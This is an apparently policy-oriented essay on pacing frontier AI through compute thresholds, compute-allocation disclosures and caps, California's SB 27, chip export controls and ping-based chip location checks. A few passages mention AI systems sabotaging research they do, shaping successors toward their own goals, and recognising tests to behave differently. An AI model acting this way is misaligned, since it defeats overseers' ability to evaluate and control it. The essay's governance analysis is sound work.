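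So far, updates to compute thresholds have not kept pace even with algorithmic progress alone. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which had not changed 28 months later. To keep covering the same capability, the threshold should by now have fallen to about 8 × 10^23 FLOP if algorithmic progress is threefold a year, or about 5 × 10^22 if it is tenfold. The lower figure is below the EU's separate line for general-purpose models.

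Yet the EU's test refers to the most advanced models, and the compute used for the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year. A threshold for selecting only those models should have risen to about 2.5 × 10^26 over the same period. Because one number cannot track both a fixed level of danger and the current frontier, a regulator who updates the threshold has to decide first which of them it stands for.

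More frequent updates would help only if the regulator knew roughly how fast the compute needed for a given capability was falling. Casper and colleagues suggest revising thresholds every three or six months. In six months, the compute needed falls by a factor of 1.7 at the slowest rate in the table, which a regulator could manage, and by almost 8 at the fastest. A regulator who assumed it fell threefold a year when it actually fell tenfold would have a threshold 11 times too high after two years.

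Lowering the threshold also makes hardware checks harder. Shavit calculates that catching a run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP takes about 30 times as many chip inspections as catching one just under 10^25. A threshold lowered to match threefold yearly progress would fall from 10^25 to 3 × 10^23 in a little over three years. With tenfold yearly progress, it would get there in about eighteen months.

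## What the computation is for

Compute thresholds apply to the amount of computation behind a single model. Several proposals from late 2026 would instead limit the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. Whether a company complied would then depend on what its computation was for.

The proposals respond to calls for "pacing", which means controlling when AI systems of a given ability appear. According to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in the summer of 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In automated AI development, AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors.

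### One job, three purposes

Suppose 1,000 chips spend a week running a model that writes programs, while other software scores the results. A safety team could use the scores to learn how often the model cheats on its tests. A product team could use them to decide whether the model is ready for a customer. A training team could train the next model on the best programs so that it writes better ones.

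The chips perform the same operations with the same weights and data for all three teams, so power meters and network taps would give the same readings. A verifier who re-ran the week's work would confirm every output but would not learn what the teams wanted it for.

The purpose of a computation can also change after the chips have finished it. A company might run the week's work as a safety test, keep the resulting programs, and train a stronger model on them six months later. An auditor can discover this only by following the results through the company, which requires records that chips don't keep.

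### Compute allocation disclosures

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, wants companies to keep such records and publish a summary. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains that auditors would have to verify the declared computation and rule out any undeclared computation. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe the process in four steps:

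1. The company logs every job in a database, with the type of chip, the chip-hours and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the entry also identifies the code, the data, any AI agent that started the job and any further jobs it launched. For customer requests, it records the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training.
2. The company converts hours on different chips into a single unit, such as hours on an H100. AI classifiers and staff sort the jobs by whether they contribute to capabilities, and the company estimates how much of its compute was idle.
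3. The company publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method and an estimated error rate. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it classed as not improving capabilities.
4. An outside auditor verifies the report.

The table shows Dean and Larsen's example of a company before and after it moves compute away from capabilities research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
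|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the output feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows together make up the capabilities share, which falls from 66% to 20%. The computation used to answer a customer's question counts towards capabilities if the company trains on the answer, even though the customer only wanted an answer.

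Hardware checks could support parts of such a report. A meter can confirm the chip-hours, and a re-run can confirm that the logged code and data produced the logged output. Sorting the jobs still takes judgement, which outsiders can test using the 30 project descriptions. If a tenth of the supposedly exempt compute went into capabilities, a sample of 30 drawn in proportion to compute would include at least one such project 96% of the time (1 − 0.9^30). If a fiftieth did, the chance would be about 45% for each report. A reader would still have to recognise the project from the company's own description.

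Some of this reporting has begun. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic plans to have embedded outside evaluators monitor such figures.

### How much a cap would slow progress

In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI self-improvement, by a year. They are not very confident in any detail of the proposal. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent disaster, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

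A cap slows progress because researchers improve AI software by testing ideas, and the tests need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If the company in the table cut its capabilities share from 66% to 15% and its labour stayed the same, its software would improve at about half the earlier rate ((15 ÷ 66)^0.45 ≈ 0.51). Labour includes work by AI agents, which also need chips, so it would probably fall too and slow progress further. The evaluation group METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that the figure falls below 50% after allowing for growth in research compute, which strengthens the case for restricting that compute.

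However, a cap on research's share of compute still lets the amount grow. A company that held research at 15% while quadrupling its chips would end up with research compute equal to 60% of its original total, nearly as much as it used for research before the cap.

### How wrong a disclosure could be

Dean and Larsen think the basic version of their scheme is too weak to verify a slowdown. A company that may have to cut its research because of what it reports has a strong reason to make the figures look good. Two of their biggest worries don't require an outright lie. The company could do capabilities work on outside computing power that the report omits, or it could put capabilities work in the wrong category. They recommend that the company explicitly state in each report that it does neither.

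They also want false reports to carry a penalty. Companies could start by including the disclosures in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, then move them into financial reports or another channel with real liability. Executives could still lie, and staff could deceive them. But a chief executive who was liable for the figures would have good reason to check them.

Dean and Larsen argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat. They do not specify in their summary of this result what the 6% is a share of. If it is a share of all the company's compute, a company that reported 15% for capabilities could really be using 21%, two-fifths more than a 15% cap allows. If it is a share of the capabilities compute, the true figure would be only about 16%. The first reading fits the rest of the disclosure better, because the other figures are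 shares of total compute. Even on that reading, Tadepalli's formula implies that software would improve only about 16% faster than intended under the cap if labour stayed the same, so the error would weaken the cap without making it useless.

### Which work counts as capabilities

A log can record exactly what a job did without showing which category the job belongs to. The definition of "capabilities activities" in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) has three aims. First, cutting the compute spent on these activities should substantially slow AI progress. Second, this should hold even when companies adjust or relabel their work to escape the category. Third, reasonable experts should largely agree on how to classify a given activity, even if they disagree about how useful it is.

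Counting everything an AI company does would achieve all three aims. Westover and Sheffield prefer to count less, partly so that companies can use their remaining compute to improve safety. They also want to leave room to serve customers, because outside access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do. In doubtful cases, they would rather count work that does not speed up AI than miss work that does. They treat activities that need little compute as negligible, although a small experiment can occasionally produce an important idea.

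If the definition of capabilities research is too broad, a company may have to count a safety project as part of it. That project then competes with the company's most profitable work for a small allowance, and will often lose.

Research into making models follow instructions more reliably is hard to classify. A safety team wants a model that doesn't do things nobody asked for, but the same improvement makes the model better at long, complicated tasks. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, so they would count all of this research. A coding assistant for customers is also hard to classify. The company can truthfully describe improving it as product development, but its own researchers can use the improved assistant to run experiments faster. Westover and Sheffield's scheme exempts "narrow" safety work and "narrow" product development, but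 they suggest dropping either exemption if it makes the definition too hard to apply.

Both definitions depend on the effects of the work, so auditors don't have to judge a researcher's motives, and a company can't escape the cap by citing good intentions. But auditors would have to predict the effects of research before anyone has seen its results.

Lifland and colleagues' August proposal would avoid much of this judgement. A company might, for example, have to spend at least 70% of its compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on "transparent" safety work, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Auditors would check that the company had published all the code and outputs from the safety work, with limited exceptions, rather than decide whether the work was really about safety. A company has little reason to make capability advances that it must immediately give to its competitors,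 but if it made them anyway, publication would spread them.

### California's SB 27

In December 2026, the California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, read the bill in detail. They support it and have advised one of its co-sponsors, so their criticisms come from people who want it to work. On their reading, it would impose two main limits from April 2027:

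- A very large developer could use no more than a fixed percentage of its compute for frontier AI research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents.
- For a fixed period after a frontier model's weights last changed, the developer could train it, evaluate it, serve it to customers or use it for safety and security. It could not use the model internally to automate frontier AI research.

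The bill does not yet specify the percentage or the length of the delay. A developer is "very large" if it has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion, including staff pay, on frontier research in the past year. From July 2027, the state's emergency services office could limit the rate of progress in other ways or set a minimum amount of compute for safety. Developers would also have to publish monthly reports on their models and compute allocation, as White writes in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

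Lifland and colleagues' main technical objection is that the two limits exempt models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, so a company could do its research with those. They think algorithms probably already improve fast enough for a new model below that threshold to beat the older, larger models that would be allowed after a delay of several months. For a new model trained with 10^25 FLOP to match a nine-month-old model trained with 10^26, the compute needed would have to fall tenfold in nine months, or about 22-fold in a year. That is within the 3-fold to 60-fold range of the earlier estimates, so their worry is reasonable but far from certain. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

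The bill also lets each developer choose how to count its operations. Suppose a developer does research on 1,000 new chips and serves customers with 9,000 old ones. If a new chip counts as four old ones, research is 31% of the total (4,000 ÷ 13,000). If it counts as two, research is 18% (2,000 ÷ 11,000). Both ratios could be defensible, since a chip's speed depends on the number format it uses. Under a 20% cap, the developer would break the law using the first ratio but comply using the second. Developers with a wider mix of chips would have more room to choose. A single conversion table for all developers would remove most of this freedom.

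Another gap concerns smaller firms. A start-up could use a large developer's newest model for AI research with no delay, and the work would not count towards the developer's cap. Lifland and colleagues fear that the results would get back to the developer. Many start-ups would do such research even without the law, so an auditor would need contracts and records of who received the results to tell ordinary business from creative compliance.

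Independent verification of the compute reports would become mandatory only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect. Until then, the regulator would have no power to audit them either, so a developer could choose its own measure, classify its own work and report its own result without any outsider entitled to check. The penalty for a violation could be $1 million or a still unspecified percentage of global revenue, whichever is greater, for each day, but the Attorney General would first have to discover the violation.

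Congress could also preempt the bill. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* describes a bipartisan draft that would override state laws on AI model development for three years, although nobody has formally introduced it.

### Delays instead of caps

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, argues for blocking the internal use of new models instead of reallocating compute. To verify a delay, an auditor needs to know which model a job used and when its weights last changed, and hashes and dated records could show both. Reallocation is harder to verify because no comparable record can show how much of an experiment was safety research.

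Lifland and colleagues proposed in August that companies be allowed to use a model for AI research only if its training had finished perhaps nine months earlier. Such a delay may also be safer, because it would postpone the point at which an AI system doing the research was capable enough to sabotage it or to shape its successor to serve its own goals.

Purpose still matters under a delay. SB 27 would let a developer use a new model for safety but not for frontier research, so someone would have to separate the two. Lifland argues that enforcing a delay needs much the same disclosures as enforcing a cap. Auditors would have to account for all the company's compute, confirm that no internal job ran a restricted model, and make sure that supposed customers were not doing research for the company.

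In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean judged compute caps to be about as good as deployment delays, or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, while a delay matters more in the long term, once AI systems do most of the research. They would ideally combine the two, as SB 27 does, but they consider the choice close and would support whichever is more politically feasible.

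### The case against caps

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, says that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, and that supporting the idea is much easier than defending one of the "many flawed mechanisms" for achieving it. Leicht still wants people to develop better mechanisms now, because policymakers may otherwise rush to adopt a bad one. Even some people who favour pacing dislike caps on a share of compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses SB 27 but reports that the commentator known as Roon has mixed feelings about it for this reason.

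A cap may also be unnecessary if the aim is more safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how a company divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, taking extra safety compute from customers, especially early on, reduced the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a more optimistic starting assumption. The best rule tested that also cut capability research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point. A minimum share for safety might therefore achieve nearly as much as a cap. But the model assumes a limit on how long any capability can be delayed, which restricts how much a cap could help. A minimum would also give companies a reason to label ordinary research as safety work, so auditors would face the same classification problem.

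Another common objection is that slowing American companies would let China catch up. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the main American advantage is having about nine times China's AI compute, not a research lead of a few months. A country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments, so it could speed up again later. Lifland and colleagues add that slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil and fewer advances to steal. Parrack's argument is weaker if export controls fail, because the advantage in chips would then shrink during the slowdown.

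A rule could also avoid the question of purpose by limiting results. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Anthropic's chief science officer responded by publishing the company's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Auditors could measure a model's loss without asking why anyone trained it. But pre-training loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within a loss limit while making its models much better at science problems and programming.

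## Where a chip is and who uses it

Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these export controls, which are the longest-running real-world test of limiting AI training through hardware. They also show how companies respond when a government publishes a technical threshold.

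### Chips designed to fit the rule

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it reached both a performance score of 4,800 and a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second. The score was the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The link speed was the rate at which the chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 scored 312 × 16 = 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it needed a licence.

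About a month later Nvidia announced the A800, an A100 with slower links. In 2023 it did the same to the H100 and sold the result as the H800.

| Chip | Speed, 16-bit (trillion operations per second) | Score | Link speed (GB per second) | Memory speed (TB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | 3.35 |
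| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | 4.8 |

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test, so the A800 and H800 also needed a licence. It also added limits based on performance per unit of chip area and extended the licence requirement to dozens of countries that it suspected of passing chips on to China, as CNAS (2024) recounts. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368. For chips with its performance per unit of area, the new rule applied from a score of 2,400.

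According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the US government required a licence for them in April 2025. The US lifted that restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports itself. In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, whose score is more than six times the H20's.

Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that a year later Washington still allows H200 sales case by case, but that Nvidia has stopped making the chips. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, remain off limits.

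### Was this creative compliance?

The A800 and H800 fit the definition of creative compliance because they satisfied the rule's text while largely defeating its purpose. The rule was meant to keep China from getting the computing power for advanced AI, but the altered chips did arithmetic as fast as the originals. Nvidia's only reason to slow the A100's links was the rule. Slower links matter when thousands of chips train one model together, but engineers can reduce the loss, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

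The H20 is a harder case. Nvidia gave up 85% of the H100's arithmetic speed, much as developer A in the earlier example accepted a weaker model to stay below a threshold. But the H20's memory was larger and faster than the H100's, and the rule did not cover memory. Generating text depends heavily on memory speed, so the H20 was well suited to the inference part of reinforcement learning. Nvidia also had fair warning in December 2023, when Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular line to enable AI work, she would put export controls on it the next day.

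Nvidia has a reasonable defence. The government chose and published the limits so that companies would know what they could sell, and Nvidia sold these chips openly. Nvidia also contends that access to American computing power ties foreign developers to American technology, an argument Tan (2026) explains in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*. The Trump administration has partly adopted this view. Tang and Tran (2026) doubt it in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, because selling H200s does not seem to have changed China's drive to build its own chips.

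The US government licenses the H200, so it can hardly claim that the much slower H20 defeated the purpose of its rule. That claim is stronger for the A800 and H800, which Nvidia sold when the government's aim was clearer. In both cases the government took about a year to change the rule in response, and Chinese companies kept the chips they had already bought.

### Location, ownership and use

Even a perfectly chosen performance limit applies only to the sale of a chip. What happens afterwards depends on where the chip is, who owns it and who runs work on it, and any of these can change without the others.

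| Location | Owner | Who runs work on it | Position under US rules in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | A Chinese company with no licence | The owner | Breach |
| Singapore | A Chinese company's subsidiary with no licence | The parent company | Breach, because since October 2023 the rules have also covered buyers with headquarters in China |
| Indonesia | An Indonesian data-centre company | A Chinese company that rents the chip | Generally lawful |
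| United States | An American cloud company | A Chinese company that rents the chip | Generally lawful |

A location check can identify the first case, but in the third it returns the same result as it would if an Indonesian bank were renting the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes this point about a chip in Singapore, which could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

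*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) treats location, user and use as separate things to verify. Sellers can screen a buyer's corporate records for hidden owners, but this works only before the sale and cannot show who uses the chip later. They can also compare the buyer's declared use with its actual business.

### How signal delay reveals location

Satellite positioning works badly for AI chips, because the signals are too weak to reach inside a data centre and are easy to fake. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes an alternative that measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message:

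1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a message, or ping.
2. The chip replies and proves its identity with a secret key built into it.
3. The server measures the time between sending the message and receiving the reply.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. This gives an upper limit on the distance:

distance ≤ 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

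Suppose the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur, about 1,900 km from the nearest part of China. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away and cannot be in China. The real distance is shorter, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and rarely take a direct route. An operator can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply may only mean that the network is busy.

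Using several landmarks can narrow down a chip's position. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* considers this method much less precise than satellite positioning but harder to fake. A document with the same title, which draws on interviews with seven professors, cites a median error of less than 100 km, depending on how many landmarks are nearby. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting such checks, gives a figure of about 50 miles (80 km). That is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to tell whether a chip has moved to another building in the same city.

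The method looks cheap. Transformer cites IAPS estimates that the necessary software update might cost less than $1 million and that worldwide coverage would take 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would then cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration on H100s used ordinary rented cloud servers as landmarks.

Avellar points out that the method shows little about chips in shipping or storage, because a chip can reply only when it is switched on and connected. Smugglers usually divert chips during transit. A smuggled chip would probably never reply, and a regulator would notice only if it had a list of the chips that should reply. The method also relies on the chip's key staying secret, and specialised security hardware has a poor record of protecting keys.

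### What location checks add against smuggling

Smuggling plainly breaks the rules, so better detection is the right remedy. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's own median estimate for those years is 466,000 chips, with a 90% range from 211,000 to 1.1 million. Many of these chips were newer models, so Epoch AI estimates that their combined computing power equals that of 660,000 H100s, or roughly a third of China's total.

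Epoch AI reached these figures using two estimates, one starting with chips that allegedly left legitimate supply chains and the other with the number of dealers in China and how much each sells. Indictments and news reports account for the equivalent of almost 300,000 H100s. The rest depends on how much smuggling goes undetected, and Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10% to 80% plausible.

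In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee he believed smuggling was happening.

In Epoch AI's second-largest case, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the missing 50,000 went to China. Regular location checks could have exposed the gap much earlier and shown which chips to look for. Investigators need other evidence to find out who is behind a purchase. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and corporate data to trace both how restricted chips reach China and the ownership of one importer that had bought $4.6 billion worth.

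Tavenner's article is an interview about an October 2026 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The researchers assessed whether physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The researchers also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. CSET recommends using pings with a small number of inspections.

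Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, expects location checks to give BIS leads by flagging chips that are in the wrong place, and to force smugglers to spend money on avoiding detection. He thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling this would deter. He also says that ping-based checks have serious limitations and that no enforcement system could stop smuggling completely. The modest but fairly convincing case for location checks is therefore that they would improve a weak system at low cost.

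### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require checks of this kind on advanced chips exported from the United States. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes new chip-tracking requirements. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote that week. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure has a good chance of becoming law.

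The Chip Security Act may require less than its supporters hope. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists pings and periodic audits as options, but also periodic certificates in which an American company confirms that it still controls its chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by an author with no legal training, quotes the March 2026 version, under which the Commerce Department would decide which method to require. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an owner could prepare for them. The first requirements could also take a year to arrive, up from 180 days in the original bill, and stronger ones could take about four years.

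In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

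Nvidia's conduct since then supports Foster. Faisal reports that on 30 November the company said it would require "neoclouds", firms that specialise in renting out AI chips, to install software that can track processors for US government audits if they are outside the United States. Together with the H100 demonstration, this makes it hard to argue that tracking is technically infeasible, though nobody has yet run it on millions of chips.

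A more serious objection is that foreign customers may distrust chips that report their location to the US government. Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's products. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the bill's text cannot be read to require a kill switch or a mechanism that disables a chip outside a permitted area.

### Renting the chip instead of buying it

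Even if every exported chip reported its position accurately, Chinese companies could still use those chips over the internet. Tan gives several examples. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI for finance and science. Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for access to 15,000 B200s. Alibaba and ByteDance appear to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. At least eleven Chinese organisations with links to the state have sought restricted American technology through foreign cloud services.

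Nobody has published a reliable total for such rentals, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes them because they are generally legal. Tan reports an argument that individual rentals may be too small to matter, since 2,300 chips are enough to fine-tune a frontier model but "orders of magnitude" too few to train one. That claim seems too strong. A B200 does about 2.3 times as much arithmetic as an H100. At the utilisation assumed for the example model, 2,300 B200s would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about eight weeks. Tencent's 15,000 could train the example model in about a month.

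Renting abroad to train a model looks like creative compliance if, without the export rule, the company would have bought the chips and kept them at home. Companies also rent for ordinary reasons, such as serving customers in Southeast Asia or avoiding the cost of building a data centre. The US government has known about these rentals for years without banning them. Tan suggests this may be deliberate, because rentals earn money for American firms, give the US government some insight into Chinese AI, and are something it can threaten to take away.

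The legal position depends partly on what counts as an export. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) explains that cloud companies have worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that selling computing power is not an export. Senator McCormick's office (2025) states that BIS has no authority to require a licence for remote access. More precisely, according to Tan, BIS can attach conditions on who may rent chips when it licenses their export to a foreign data centre, but it has not done so. For a data centre inside the United States, there is usually no export to license.

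The Remote Access Security Act would close both gaps. The House passed it on 12 January 2026, and it then waited in the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. It would let BIS apply export controls to remote use that "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, as quoted in Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The defence bill released in December goes further. It would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, according to Chris McGuire, a former White House official cited by Shepardson and Freifeld. It would also ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.

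Supporters argue that it makes no sense to ban selling a chip to a company while letting the same company rent it. Opponents expect China to retaliate, perhaps by restricting rare earths again, and fear that data centres in Southeast Asia would turn to Chinese chips to avoid the paperwork. They also point out that the threat of a ban loses its value once the government has carried it out.

A licence requirement would make unlicensed rental a breach of the rules, but a location check would still not detect it. The cloud company would have to know who its customers really were, and a restricted company can rent through a shell company or spread its work over several data centres. Tan proposes starting with companies already on the US government's restricted list and their affiliates, and auditing any renter whose use exceeds a certain amount of compute, though renters could avoid an audit by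 staying below that amount.

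## Rules and inspections that reach past the hardware

Lawmakers can write rules that depend less on numerical limits, or send people to investigate what sensors cannot record. Tax authorities, bank supervisors and arms inspectors have tried both for decades, with mixed results.

### Clauses against avoidance

A general anti-avoidance clause lets the authorities disregard an arrangement made to escape a rule. Canada's income tax law has had one since 1988. A court asks whether the taxpayer gained a tax benefit, whether avoiding tax was a main reason for the arrangement, and whether the result abuses the purpose of the law. If all three are true, the authorities calculate the tax as if the arrangement had not happened.

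In *Deans Knight* (2023), the Supreme Court of Canada used the clause against a scheme that resembled the orphan subsidiaries of the 1980s. A company had large unused tax losses, and the law would restrict their use if anyone acquired control of the company, meaning a majority of the votes. An investor obtained much the same power by contract without acquiring a majority. The court held that this abused the purpose of the restriction, although it satisfied the text.

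A compute law could work the same way. If a developer arranged its training mainly to stay below a threshold, and the result defeated the threshold's purpose, the regulator would ignore the arrangement when counting the computation. Developer C passed a half-trained model to a second firm to avoid testing, so the regulator would correct its total from 1.8 × 10^25 to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and developer C would have to allow the testing. The clause would not apply to developer A's weaker model or developer B's efficient method.

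Critics usually complain that nobody can tell in advance what such a clause forbids, and Britain tried to address this when it adopted its own in 2013. The British clause applies only to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action, and the tax authority must ask a panel of independent experts for an opinion before using it. The panel's first opinion, in 2017, went against a company that had rewarded staff with gold bullion, a scheme similar to the wine bonuses described earlier. Parliament gave companies three years of warning before adding a penalty of 60% of the tax in 2016.

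Delay is a bigger problem for AI than vagueness. The judgment in *Deans Knight* came fourteen years after the 2009 scheme. A tax authority can still collect the money with interest after that long, but no regulator can recall a model that people have downloaded. A clause in a compute law would therefore have to apply before release, for example by letting developers ask for a binding ruling on a planned arrangement, as Canadian taxpayers can. The regulator would also need evidence of why the developer chose the arrangement, which hardware checks don't provide.

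### Designating a model below the threshold

The European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk without having to prove the provider's motive. An annex to the AI Act lists what the Commission should consider, including benchmark results, the tools a model can use, the quality of its training data and its number of users. A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt a designation by sending the Commission a formal alert. The provider can ask for a reassessment, but not until six months after the decision.

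The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates large online platforms, similarly combines a numerical presumption with discretion. The Commission has used that discretion in both directions. In 2023 it accepted that Gmail and Outlook.com were not "gatekeepers", although both had enough users to qualify. In April 2024 it designated Apple's iPadOS, which had too few. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, tried to rebut the presumption and lost in court. So a threshold with exceptions on both sides can work in practice, at least for well-known companies.

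A model that nobody outside the company knows about is harder to designate. A provider below the threshold has no duty to notify the Commission, so the Commission has to learn of the model's abilities from published results, the scientific panel or a tip. Designation can also be slow. The iPadOS decision took almost eight months, and Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so a designation at that speed could arrive after similar models were available for download.

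The right to rebut the presumption carries less risk, because the provider must still meet its duties while the Commission decides. But it favours companies that can afford to gather the evidence.

### Triggers based on tested capability

A law could instead impose duties on any developer when tests show that its model has a dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through producing a pathogen. The duties would be the same whether the ability came from a large training run, a rival's model or a better algorithm.

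Applying such a trigger takes judgement, even when the evaluators have excellent information. Anthropic set itself an early-warning threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

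A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), tried to measure the speed-up itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the central estimate was about twice the earlier rate, but METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Different ways of analysing the benchmark scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times. If a law imposed duties once progress reached 1.5 times the old rate, a company could find a credible analysis that put it above or below that threshold. The amount of compute used for a training run is much less uncertain.

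Developers can also game tests, as Heim and Koessler warned. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, lists this "evaluation awareness" in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) as one of three reasons why testing only the finished model is not enough. The other two are that some of the worst risks arise when a company uses a model internally before release, and that risk depends on the company's safeguards as well as on the model.

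Volkswagen's software also behaved differently during a test. Since 2017, the EU has required road tests of new types of car alongside the laboratory test. The nearest equivalent for AI is to examine records of what a model did in ordinary use, and evaluators need access to the company's systems to do this.

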